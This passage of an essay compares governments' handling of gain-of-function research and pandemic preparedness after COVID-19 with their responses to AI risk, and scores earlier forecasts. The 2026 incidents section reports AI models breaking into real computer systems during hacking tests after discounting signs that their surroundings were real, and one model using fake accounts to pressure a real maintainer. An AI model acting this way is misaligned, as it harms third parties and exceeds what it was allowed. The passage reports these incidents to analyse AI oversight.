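Few prominent biosecurity experts asked for a ban. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had pushed for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, wanted stricter and more open review. In July 2024, he joined Tom Inglesby and Anita Cicero of Johns Hopkins in arguing that oversight should extend to research the government doesn't fund, as Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *New policy would boost oversight of risky research* (2024) reports. David Relman and Megan Palmer of Stanford were among those calling for a reset of American and global policy. Microbiologists were more worried about losing useful research.

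Soares partly anticipated this, writing that his point would also hold for any equivalent feat of coordination that experts on biological risk considered a better target. By that standard, the American government came fairly close in 2024. Lipsitch gave the new policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), and complained mainly that the public would learn too little about the reviews. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist who had often warned against obstructing useful research, was also largely favourable. A policy that satisfied both of them is better evidence of competence than a ban would have been. But the policy took four years from the start of the review, and another administration scrapped it the day before it was due to take effect.

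The "valiant effort" in his third step is harder to find. When readers on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what people had tried, nobody listed campaigns to stop the research or even policy papers. The closest answer described how Congress had dropped a large sum for pandemic preparedness, which is a separate matter. Another reader observed that far more effective altruists were interested in AI policy than in biological risk, and that even those interested in biological risk mostly worked on other things. Someone with experience of British policy during the pandemic concluded that it was easy to influence and that too few people were trying.

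The practice run was supposed to test both how governments respond to a warning and how well a small group of outsiders can influence them. If hardly anyone lobbied for restrictions, the absence of restrictions in 2022 is weak evidence about outsiders' influence. It is still evidence about how governments respond, since people who hope a warning shot will lead governments to act usually expect them to do so without much prompting. One reader who knew the policy world added that activists normally expect to spend six to ten years on a significant reform. By that measure Soares gave up early, though there may be less time than that after an AI warning shot.

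### Failing at the easier task

The fourth step drew the most important reply, from Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI. He wrote that a government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at an objectively easier one, because governments are big, diverse and crazy. He called this the only viable counterargument he had heard, but he didn't think it justified much optimism, and suggested perhaps a 10 percent chance that governments would behave sanely about AGI. He thought the argument would be more convincing with examples of governments handling something harder than COVID-19 well.

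Failure at an easier task proves that a harder one will fail too only if nobody ever fails at the first and succeeds at the second. Otherwise the failure is ordinary evidence, and its strength depends on how closely the two abilities are correlated. Suppose a government is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Suppose also that, after a suitable warning, a competent government has a 60 percent chance of restricting dangerous pathogen research and a 30 percent chance of restraining AI, which is much harder. For an incompetent government, the chances are 20 percent and 3 percent.

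In this invented example, the chance of restraining AI is 16.5 percent before anyone knows whether the government will restrict gain-of-function research, and it falls to 12 percent if the government fails to do so. That drop is a reason for pessimism, but 12 percent is still well above zero. Soares's wording suggests that he thought the ability to restrict the research and the ability to restrain AI were much more tightly linked than this example assumes.

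Nuclear non-proliferation was the best example offered of success at a harder task. A commenter guessed that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons had been much harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, because countries want the weapons far more than the research. Another agreed about the difficulty but pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They could also pressure smaller states, many of which relied on one of them for protection.

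This explains the success, but it doesn't refute Kokotajlo, as the first commenter pointed out. Governments still managed something harder than what they failed at in 2022. The explanation suggests that difficulty matters less than whether the most powerful countries gain from a restriction. A bad enough AI accident might give the United States and China a shared reason to prevent reckless development. But the nuclear powers were stopping other countries from building what they had already built, whereas with AGI the United States and China would have to stop themselves too.

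One commenter recalled a finding by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. The examples were chemical weapons, which are not very effective in modern war; human cloning; and ozone-depleting chemicals, which had good substitutes. Gain-of-function research seems to fit this pattern, which makes the failure to ban it more embarrassing, but AGI clearly doesn't. Yudkowsky made a similar point about comparing AGI to nuclear weapons, saying the comparison would be closer if bombs produced streams of gold but set fire to the atmosphere when someone turned up the flow past an unpredictable threshold.

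Others listed successes such as fixing the Y2K bug and tracking asteroids. A defender of Soares answered that in his view AGI is harder than anything governments have ever handled well, so past successes don't reach the required level either. If that is right, the pandemic was hardly needed as evidence, because someone who believes this would already have been pessimistic about governments in 2019.

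### Warning shots that work through developers

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, objected that Soares was focusing on the wrong audience, because a warning shot could matter through its effect on the companies developing AI, whatever governments do. Another reader with the same idea expected a warning shot to convince more people that the risk is real, bring more people into alignment research, and make it easier to persuade companies to adopt particular safety techniques. A third thought the leading companies might agree to slow down, which could give safety researchers a couple of extra years.

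Soares's four steps don't address this, since they concern only governments, but the history of pathogen research provides some evidence about it. In 2012 flu researchers stopped their own experiments because of a public outcry, although nobody had fallen ill. The halt lasted about a year and ended when they judged that they had answered the criticism. After 2020, with millions dead, there was no comparable halt. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* describes how Boston University defended a disputed coronavirus study in the autumn of 2022 by arguing that federal rules did not cover it because the government had not funded it.

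Researchers may have reacted this way because most of them didn't believe their field had caused the pandemic. AI developers might react differently to an accident they had plainly caused. They would also lose much more money by stopping than flu researchers did, and each would worry about rivals who carried on.

### What the restriction of 2025 implies

One reader asked Soares whether he would noticeably change his estimate of how helpful a warning shot would be if governments restricted gain-of-function research within a year. Congress passed a narrow restriction within three months, as part of the Consolidated Appropriations Act of December 2022. It barred the health department from funding foreign organizations in countries of concern to research pathogens with pandemic potential, but did not apply to laboratories in the United States. The much broader order came about two and a half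 years after his post. Both are evidence against concluding from the third step that the American government would never act.

The restriction came about through bitter partisan politics, not through sensible advisers slowly becoming more senior, as the optimists of 2022 had expected. In his executive order, Trump accused the Biden administration of recklessness and said that COVID-19 had revealed the risk of gain-of-function research. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* is typical of the hostile coverage. The politics remained bitter in 2026. The day after NIH announced the new policy, Anthony Fauci, who had led its infectious disease institute during the pandemic, declined to answer questions at a Republican-led Senate hearing. In August a Senate committee voted along party lines to hold him in contempt,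 according to Global News' *Fauci faces possible contempt charge after U.S. Senate committee vote* (2026).

One party's anger produced a stronger restriction on gain-of-function research than a decade of argument among experts had. Wei Dai had predicted that politicization would prevent an effective response to AI risk, but if AI harms people in a way that one party can blame on its opponents or on a group it dislikes, a similar restriction could follow quickly.

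The restriction was also crude. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, describes 40 projects that NIH suspended in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Others involved antibodies and no pathogens. Lipsitch, who cautiously supported the order, said the 2026 policy's possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. A critic could say that the government stopped studying a treatable disease while leaving people free to design new pathogens on a computer, which closely resembles Yudkowsky's rule.

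How much the order should raise anyone's estimate for AI depends on how strongly it indicates competence. In the example above, a restriction would raise the chance of restraining AI from 16.5 percent to about 23 percent, assuming a competent government is three times as likely as an incompetent one to impose it. If a party angry with scientists would have imposed the restriction whether or not the government was competent, it is not evidence of competence, and the estimate should stay at 16.5 percent. It would instead suggest that governments can adopt strong measures for reasons that have little to do with competence, which makes outcomes harder to predict in both directions.

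The order is also far from what Soares asked for. It binds only one country, and Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* quotes a former senior health official from a Trump administration as saying that more laboratories now do this kind of work. Another president could withdraw the ban, as happened to the 2024 policy, unless Congress passes a law. A House bill of June 2025 would give the order the force of law. In September 2025 a Senate committee approved the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which would create a permanent board to review funding for such research.

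The government restricted gain-of-function research mainly by withholding funding, which was possible because it was the main funder. That was one of Soares's reasons for calling the case easy. Ending government funding for AI research would barely affect the leading companies, so restraining them would take the kind of law that the government has not yet managed to pass for privately funded work on pathogens.

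## Preparation for the next pandemic

The American ban on funding gain-of-function research came out of a partisan fight. Preparation for the next pandemic is a fairer test of whether governments learn from a disaster, because hardly any politician in 2021 openly opposed it. COVID-19 had already shown the danger, and most of the remedies were familiar and cost little compared with the pandemic itself.

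### What governments promised and what they paid

In September 2021 the Biden administration estimated that preparing for the next pandemic would cost $65.3 billion over 7 to 10 years, including $24.2 billion for vaccines (White House, *American Pandemic Preparedness*, 2021). The plan aimed to design, test and review a vaccine against any human virus within 100 days of recognizing the threat, and to make enough for the whole world within 200 days. On that timetable, a COVID-19 vaccine would have been ready in May 2020.

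The plan put American losses from COVID-19 at $16 trillion. If a similar pandemic comes every 20 years, the average loss is $800 billion a year, and a programme costing at most $9.3 billion a year pays for itself by preventing 1.2 percent of the damage. Those assumptions favour the plan, but even if the loss is only $5 trillion and the chance of a pandemic is 1 percent a year, the programme breaks even by preventing less than a fifth of the damage.

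The administration had first proposed $30 billion over four years, and now wanted $15 to 20 billion immediately, according to NY1 (2021). It put the request into a large spending bill, which failed in the Senate in December 2021. In March 2022 it asked for $88.2 billion. This included $12.1 billion for research at NIH, according to the White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022). Congress didn't approve that request either.

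*Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19*, an angry LessWrong essay written almost six years after the outbreak, compares what governments announced with what arrived.

| Programme | Announced | Received by the time of the essay |
|---|---|---|
| American preparedness request of 2022 | $88.2 billion | about $0.77 billion |
| HERA, the European Union's health emergency authority, 2022–2027 | €4.5 billion | about €3.6 billion |
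| Pandemic Fund, which pays for preparedness in poorer countries | $3 billion | $3.1 billion |

The essay gives €3.28 billion for HERA, but the four amounts it lists add up to €3.64 billion. As one reader pointed out, the table shows few broken promises. The Pandemic Fund got what donors had pledged, HERA had most of its money with two years to go, and Congress never promised the $88.2 billion. But donors pledged little to the Pandemic Fund, given that the WHO and the World Bank had estimated in 2022 that preparedness needed another $10.5 billion of international money every year.

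The American figure is also too bleak, because it leaves out Project NextGen, a $5 billion programme for better coronavirus vaccines and treatments that the Biden administration started in 2023 with leftover emergency money. But the programme was aimed at the last pandemic's virus, and the 2021 plan had warned against "preparing for yesterday's war".

The essay blames forgetting. The same reader asked whether people had forgotten or had never cared. The second is more likely, because the virus was still killing roughly 2,000 Americans a day when the White House published its plan. Another reader thought that voters don't demand prevention, and an older study supports this. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although they estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15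 in later damage. This is Yudkowsky's first cause of inadequacy, in which decision-makers gain little from helping others. The people who would benefit from preparation are the victims of a pandemic that may come under another government.

### The cuts of 2025

In 2025 the American government also stopped work that was already under way. In May the health department cancelled about $766 million in awards to Moderna for mRNA vaccines against pandemic flu. In August it wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that these vaccines don't protect well against infections of the upper airways. He preferred vaccines made from whole, inactivated viruses, an older method to which the department had allocated $500 million.

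Kennedy had a point about infection, because the COVID-19 vaccines did little to prevent it once Omicron arrived. But their main benefit was preventing deaths, and the main advantage of mRNA in a pandemic is speed, since a manufacturer needs only the genetic sequence to begin. CEPI later offered Moderna up to about $54 million for the final trial of its bird flu vaccine, so that project continued with much less money.

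Other funders would struggle to replace the United States altogether. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat tracks progress towards the 100-day target, which other rich countries share. Its *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report* (2026) found that research funding had fallen for most pathogens and types of product, and that most candidate products were stuck in the first phase of human trials. Funding for adaptable vaccine technologies had held up, but most of it was American. European governments were also cutting their aid budgets. ISGlobal (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026 total foreign aid was set to fall by about a third in France, 36 percent in Germany and 45 percent in Britain.

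### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and had a text after 13 formal rounds, according to IISD. The preamble to the WHO (2025) resolution lists unequal access to vaccines and other products as one of the main reasons for the treaty. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports that a committee approved the Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to 0, with 11 abstentions. The full assembly adopted it the next day, 20 May 2025.

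Countries that join the pandemic agreement must plan for prevention and surveillance, strengthen their health systems and regulators, and cooperate on research and supplies. Most of these duties let each government decide how much to do, and the text denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. The last dispute was over whether companies could be made to share their technology. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) describes a final day of negotiations that ran for over 24 hours without a break. The negotiators settled on sharing by mutual agreement.

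The treaty's firmest commitment concerns vaccines, tests and treatments. According to MyJoyOnline, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to 20 percent of what they produce during a pandemic, at least half of it free. In return, they would get samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. Negotiators postponed the annex that will set out how this exchange works, and no country can sign the treaty until the assembly has adopted the annex.

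*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals for sharing pathogen samples and data. Under the African countries' model, the country that finds a pathogen keeps control of the samples and raw data, and users accept legal obligations before they get access. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with looser conditions for some users. Both models include binding contracts but differ over when obligations begin. More than 80 countries, mostly African or developing, submitted draft contracts that would apply from the start. The EU and other rich countries answered that this could slow early research, burden small companies and drive users to other data sources.

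That last possibility weakens the poorer countries' position. China got no promise of vaccines in return for publishing the coronavirus genome, which anyone could then use. Pakistan's delegate replied in November 2026 that data being available somewhere is different from timely and traceable access, and that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). This implied threat has a precedent in Indonesia, which stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because it expected companies to turn them into vaccines it couldn't afford.

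The assembly was supposed to adopt the annex in May 2026 but extended the talks by a year. In September negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", though delegations told Ramakrishnan (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026) that their positions were converging. In mid-November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirmed that member states were aiming for May 2027.

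In late 2026, no country had signed the Pandemic Agreement, which needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The WHO's tobacco control treaty needed only 40 and took effect 21 months after its adoption. If negotiators meet their new deadline and ratification moves at the same pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029, nine years after the outbreak.

### The amended regulations and the American withdrawal

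WHO members had more success with the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. In June 2024 they adopted amendments, which came into force in September 2025. The amendments require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations, and they set up a mechanism to help poorer countries find the money to carry them out. They also create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency".

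That new level addresses a failure of 2020, when many governments acted only around the time the WHO used the word "pandemic". The WHO can now declare a pandemic emergency when a disease is at high risk of spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, even if it has not yet done so, provided it also needs a coordinated international response. The coronavirus arguably met that description by the end of January 2020, but governments might not have acted on a declaration then.

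The regulations moved faster partly because an amendment binds every member that doesn't reject it in time, whereas a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it.

The United States was already leaving the WHO when it rejected the amendments in July 2025. Trump had ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, citing the organization's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the size of American contributions. The order also ended American participation in the treaty talks. The withdrawal took effect a year after the order, and the WHO lost its largest funder. Members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, down from the $5.3 billion officials first proposed, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). At the same meeting, members raised membership fees by 20 percent, so the remaining countries made up some of the loss.

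The United States then opposed a nonbinding UN declaration on pandemics. The General Assembly had planned to adopt it by consensus in September 2026, but had to hold a vote in October. It passed by 153 to 3, with Argentina and Israel also voting against it, according to allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus* (2026). The vote shows wide agreement. An earlier declaration, from 2023, had also been easy to agree on, but the Independent Panel judged in *The power to lead for a safer world* (2025) that it had brought "not enough material progress".

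### What got better

The CDC started a national system for testing sewage in September 2020, and it grew to more than a thousand sites. Sewage testing can detect a virus even when infected people can't get tested, a capability the United States needed in February 2020. By 2024 officials were also using the system to look for bird flu. In its 2026 budget request, the Trump administration proposed cutting the system's funding from about $125 million a year to about $25 million.

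Researchers have also become much faster at starting vaccine trials. Rwanda declared an outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, in September 2024, and health workers were receiving an experimental vaccine nine days later. In early 2025 Uganda began a trial of a vaccine against the Sudan species of Ebola four days after declaring an outbreak. In both cases researchers already had a candidate vaccine ready, and the goal of the 2021 plan was to have one for every family of viruses. IPPS's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* also reports stronger regulators and more manufacturing capacity in Africa.

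Vaccine distribution hasn't kept up. COVID-19 vaccines took 17 months to reach low-income countries, and mpox vaccines took 24 to 27 months, according to The Week's *Is the world becoming more vulnerable to future pandemics?* (2026). The mpox delay was longer even though a suitable vaccine already existed when the outbreak began.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which had warned of a pandemic in September 2019, concluded in May 2026 that the world is not safer than it was a decade ago (*The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage*, 2026). The Board found that new initiatives had improved parts of preparedness, but political division, ecological damage and travel had raised the risk by at least as much. Aid for health had fallen to its lowest level since 2009.

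The world could therefore have learned something and still be "not safer". The board may also lean towards gloom because its job is to warn governments, though it was right in 2019. Its mandate ends in 2026 and that of IPPS in 2027, and governments have not agreed on a permanent replacement. The Independent Panel's *Improving Monitoring of Pandemic Risk, Prevention, Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2026) describes existing monitoring as fragmented, underfunded and largely reliant on what countries report about themselves.

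So "almost nothing" is too strong. The LessWrong essay also claims that almost nobody is trying to work out what went wrong, but a reader listed official inquiries in Britain, Sweden, Norway, Australia, New Zealand and several other countries. Another reader objected that the essay equates learning with spending, when some of the most useful reforms would cost very little, such as removing obstacles to human challenge trials. The essay is most accurate about the United States, which had the most money and spent very little of it on new preparations.

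The essay's remark about AI is harder to answer. Like others before it, the essay treats pandemics as the easier case, but it adds a reason. Outbreaks happen regularly and most are small, while there might be only one warning about AI. South Korea needed the experience of MERS to prepare for COVID-19, and Rwanda and Uganda could prepare because they face repeated outbreaks of Ebola and related viruses. If governments learn mainly by repetition, one AI disaster may not teach them much.

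### Attention, trust and backlash

In April 2020, 45 percent of Americans told the polling company Gallup that the virus was the country's most important problem. By the summer of 2022, very few did. Attention to a crisis fades, and a government can prepare for that by passing lasting laws and budgets while people still care.

The loss of trust is more damaging, because it left some countries less able to respond than if the pandemic had never happened. The Pew Research Center found that 87 percent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, and 76 percent in October 2024. The share fell from 85 to 66 percent among Republicans and from 91 to 88 percent among Democrats. By September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws limiting the powers of public health officials. The share of American kindergartners exempt from a required vaccine rose from 2.5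 percent before the pandemic to 3.6 percent in 2024–25. The GPMB found that worldwide measures of trust, polarization and civil liberties had not recovered by 2024, according to The Week.

Some of this backlash is reasonable. A law requiring a governor to get the legislature's approval for a long lockdown may prevent abuse. But other restrictions took away tools that health officials would need against a deadlier virus. People who blamed the virus for their losses wanted more preparation, while people who blamed the response wanted to limit the powers of the officials responsible. One reader of the LessWrong essay, writing about New Zealand, called the response "severely overwrought" and thought it had taught people a lifelong lesson about unchecked power, the opposite of the lesson the essay called for.

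Poor preparation makes such a backlash more likely. The GPMB found that many governments had resorted to highly disruptive restrictions because their surveillance was late, their testing weak and their contact tracing inadequate. The restrictions then turned people against the agencies that would have to prepare for the next pandemic. A similar backlash could follow an AI warning shot. A government that cannot find and stop one dangerous system might shut down many harmless ones that people rely on, and the users who lost them could become the strongest opponents of further restraint.

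## How governments have responded to warnings about AI

Yudkowsky made his forecasts in September 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT and gave most politicians a reason to think about AI. By the end of 2026, governments had talked about AI's dangers far more than he expected, set up some capable offices to study them, and passed a few laws, but they had done very little to restrain AI development.

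### Summits and declarations

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration there. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, either through misuse or because the models didn't do what people intended.

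Yudkowsky had thought that two governments might hold a high-level discussion between two cabinet officials. Exactly that happened in April 2024, when the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, agreed that their countries would test models together. The Bletchley summit had already gone well beyond such a discussion.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement resembles the Cold War hotline, which Yudkowsky took as the upper limit of what governments could manage. But it didn't require either country to install anything, as the hotline did, or to give up anything it was known to want, and it included no way to check compliance.

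Interest in safety then dropped. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Interest had returned by 2026. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that year's UN General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. Many of them were presumably worried about jobs or disinformation rather than AGI.

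### A taskforce copied from the vaccine programme

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on the most capable AI models, with £100 million in initial funding. It said the taskforce was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, a small team that Britain set up in spring 2020 under Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who reported directly to the prime minister. That team hired outsiders, skipped much of the usual procedure and ordered several kinds of vaccine before anyone knew which would work.

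The AI taskforce copied this approach to staffing. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, also reported to the prime minister, and he recruited researchers from universities and AI companies within months. Shortly before his appointment, he published an essay calling for a slower race towards what he called "God-like AI". He was the kind of well-placed adviser Kulveit thought could make a difference. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

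In this case, a government learned from COVID-19 and applied the lesson to AI before any disaster. Yudkowsky's simplest guess about how governments react, in his chat with Ngo, was "They don't", and this case is a counterexample.

The AI institute was modelled on Bingham's team but lacks what made that team powerful, which was money to spend on something companies wanted to sell. The institute needs companies to let it test their models, and it cannot stop a release if it finds something alarming. As with sewage testing, someone else has to act on what it finds.

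The United States founded a similar institute in November 2023. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety".

### Laws on the most capable models

The European Union went furthest in law. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, and since August 2025 it has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models that could pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but it left the duties for the most capable models in place. In August 2026 it gained the power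 to enforce those duties, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

A developer must tell the Commission about such a model but doesn't need permission to release it. The Commission can demand that the developer restrict or withdraw the model after release. The FDA first handled antibody tests the same way. This approach works only if somebody can still withdraw the model.

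China requires companies to get something close to permission before they offer some generative AI services to the public. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register if their services could influence public opinion, and hundreds have done so. The assessment is largely about political content, so a system could pass it and still be dangerous. But China already has officials who are used to checking models before release, and it could have them check for other things too.

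American federal policy on AI reversed when the presidency changed hands, as did policy on gain-of-function research. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers to report safety tests of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

Some states passed laws instead. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. A year later he signed a milder one, Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar bill in December 2025.

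California's fines go up to $1 million per violation. The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single fine is less than 0.2 percent of what such a company takes in each year.

The states' laws also face federal opposition. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

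Britain, which had hosted the summit and built the institute, was slower to legislate. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but more than a year later it had not introduced a bill.

### What governments held back

None of these laws limits how capable a model may become. The most substantial restriction any government has imposed is on hardware. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The ban cost American companies billions of dollars in sales, so Ngo was right that governments will sometimes restrict a new technology at great expense. But its purpose was to keep the United States ahead of China. Trump loosened it in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell one of its better chips to approved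 Chinese customers if the US government got a quarter of the proceeds.

The best example of the caution Ngo had in mind is a small one from Italy. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. The authority let it return after OpenAI added privacy notices and a check on users' ages. As regulators had done with the AstraZeneca vaccine, the authority used a power it already had and relented within weeks. Unlike the vaccine suspensions, this one did not spread, as other European regulators opened inquiries but allowed the service to continue.

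### The accidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI models broke into computer systems they were not supposed to touch. Anthropic disclosed four such cases between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that these happened during tests of the models' hacking ability. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had given them internet access. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued the task. Anthropic judged this reckless and misaligned, though it found no attempt to hide anything. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN in August and *The Indian Express* in September.

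The British institute had its own accident in July, when an Anthropic model it was testing attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No harm resulted, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real and unconnected person.

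These incidents can be read in different ways, but they fit the definition of a warning shot because they were near misses that pointed to the larger danger, even if nobody was hurt. Alignment researchers have worried about models ignoring signs that they are harming real people, and this happened at three leading companies within a few months. A sceptic can rightly object that people set up the tests badly and asked the models to hack. The CDC's test kits became contaminated in roughly the same way, through ordinary carelessness by people in a hurry.

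It is harder to find a binding rule that any government changed because of these warnings. Within about two months of Anthropic's last disclosure, there were a UN Security Council meeting on AI, a White House accord and an international declaration, but officials had other reasons for all of these. The clearest trace of the warnings is in the Paris declaration of 9 November, whose signatories saw value in quickly sharing information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

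California's reporting rule probably didn't cover these accidents. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer, but not one that attacks a stranger's computer by mistake. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they are much more common than crashes. A government that learns of AI accidents only after someone is hurt misses most of what it could have learned earlier.

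The developers seem to have reacted more than governments did. When the British institute repeated its test on newer Anthropic models, the models attacked less often. This somewhat supports Hubinger's earlier claim to Soares that a warning shot could work through companies. But the newer models also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it isn't clear how much better they would behave outside a test.

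### The autumn of 2026

On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, France did not sign the call. Seven weeks later, France was organizing its own declaration.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of most of the leading American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor check them, and create a committee of each board to read the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the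 same day that how to address the risks was still under discussion.

Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) describes its task as coordinating the federal effort to keep the United States in the lead while protecting Americans' interests. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that the bad elements of AI must be managed carefully but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

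The Paris Call of 9 November is more specific than the accord. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to having mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. They also commit to disclosing known risks and, "where appropriate", supporting testing by independent evaluators. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. A French safety group complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Without such limits, the commitment to have shutdown mechanisms does not oblige a company to use them in any particular case.

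Sources disagree about who signed the declaration. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch government lists nine of each, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports that the declaration is open to new signatories, which may explain the extra countries. Neither list includes China, Google, Meta or the United States, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. Google and Meta had both signed the White House accord, and they were two of the three companies whose models had broken into other people's systems.

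In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said this was the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

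Although an essay binds nobody, going slowly becomes less risky for both countries if Chinese leaders believe, as Salamon did in 2013, that nobody would benefit from winning the race, and American leaders learn that they believe this. Trump's remark about regulation, made the same month, gave the Chinese roughly the opposite impression of the United States.

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from each other's accidents. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he was speaking at a summit on AI safety in Barbados,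 where he also said that governments too often "are playing catch-up".

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the UN had two new bodies to build on. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) describes them as a forum where every country has a say and a scientific panel that gives every country the same evidence. The panel could be useful, because governments in early 2020 lacked an agreed account of how dangerous the virus was. But a year is very short. The Pandemic Agreement took more than three years to negotiate and still has no annex, even though it concerns a danger that had already killed millions. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to keep pressing governments.

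### Scoring the forecasts

| Kind of response | Yudkowsky's forecast in 2021 | What had happened by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | Maybe one discussion between two cabinet officials | Several summits, a declaration signed by 28 countries, a statement by the American and Chinese presidents | Much too pessimistic |
| Institutions | Probably no advance reaction by a government such as the American or British that is greater and more effective than its reaction to pandemics before 2020 | Britain built an expert institute that tests new models; the United States built a similar one | Too pessimistic about effort, at least in Britain; effectiveness is unknown |
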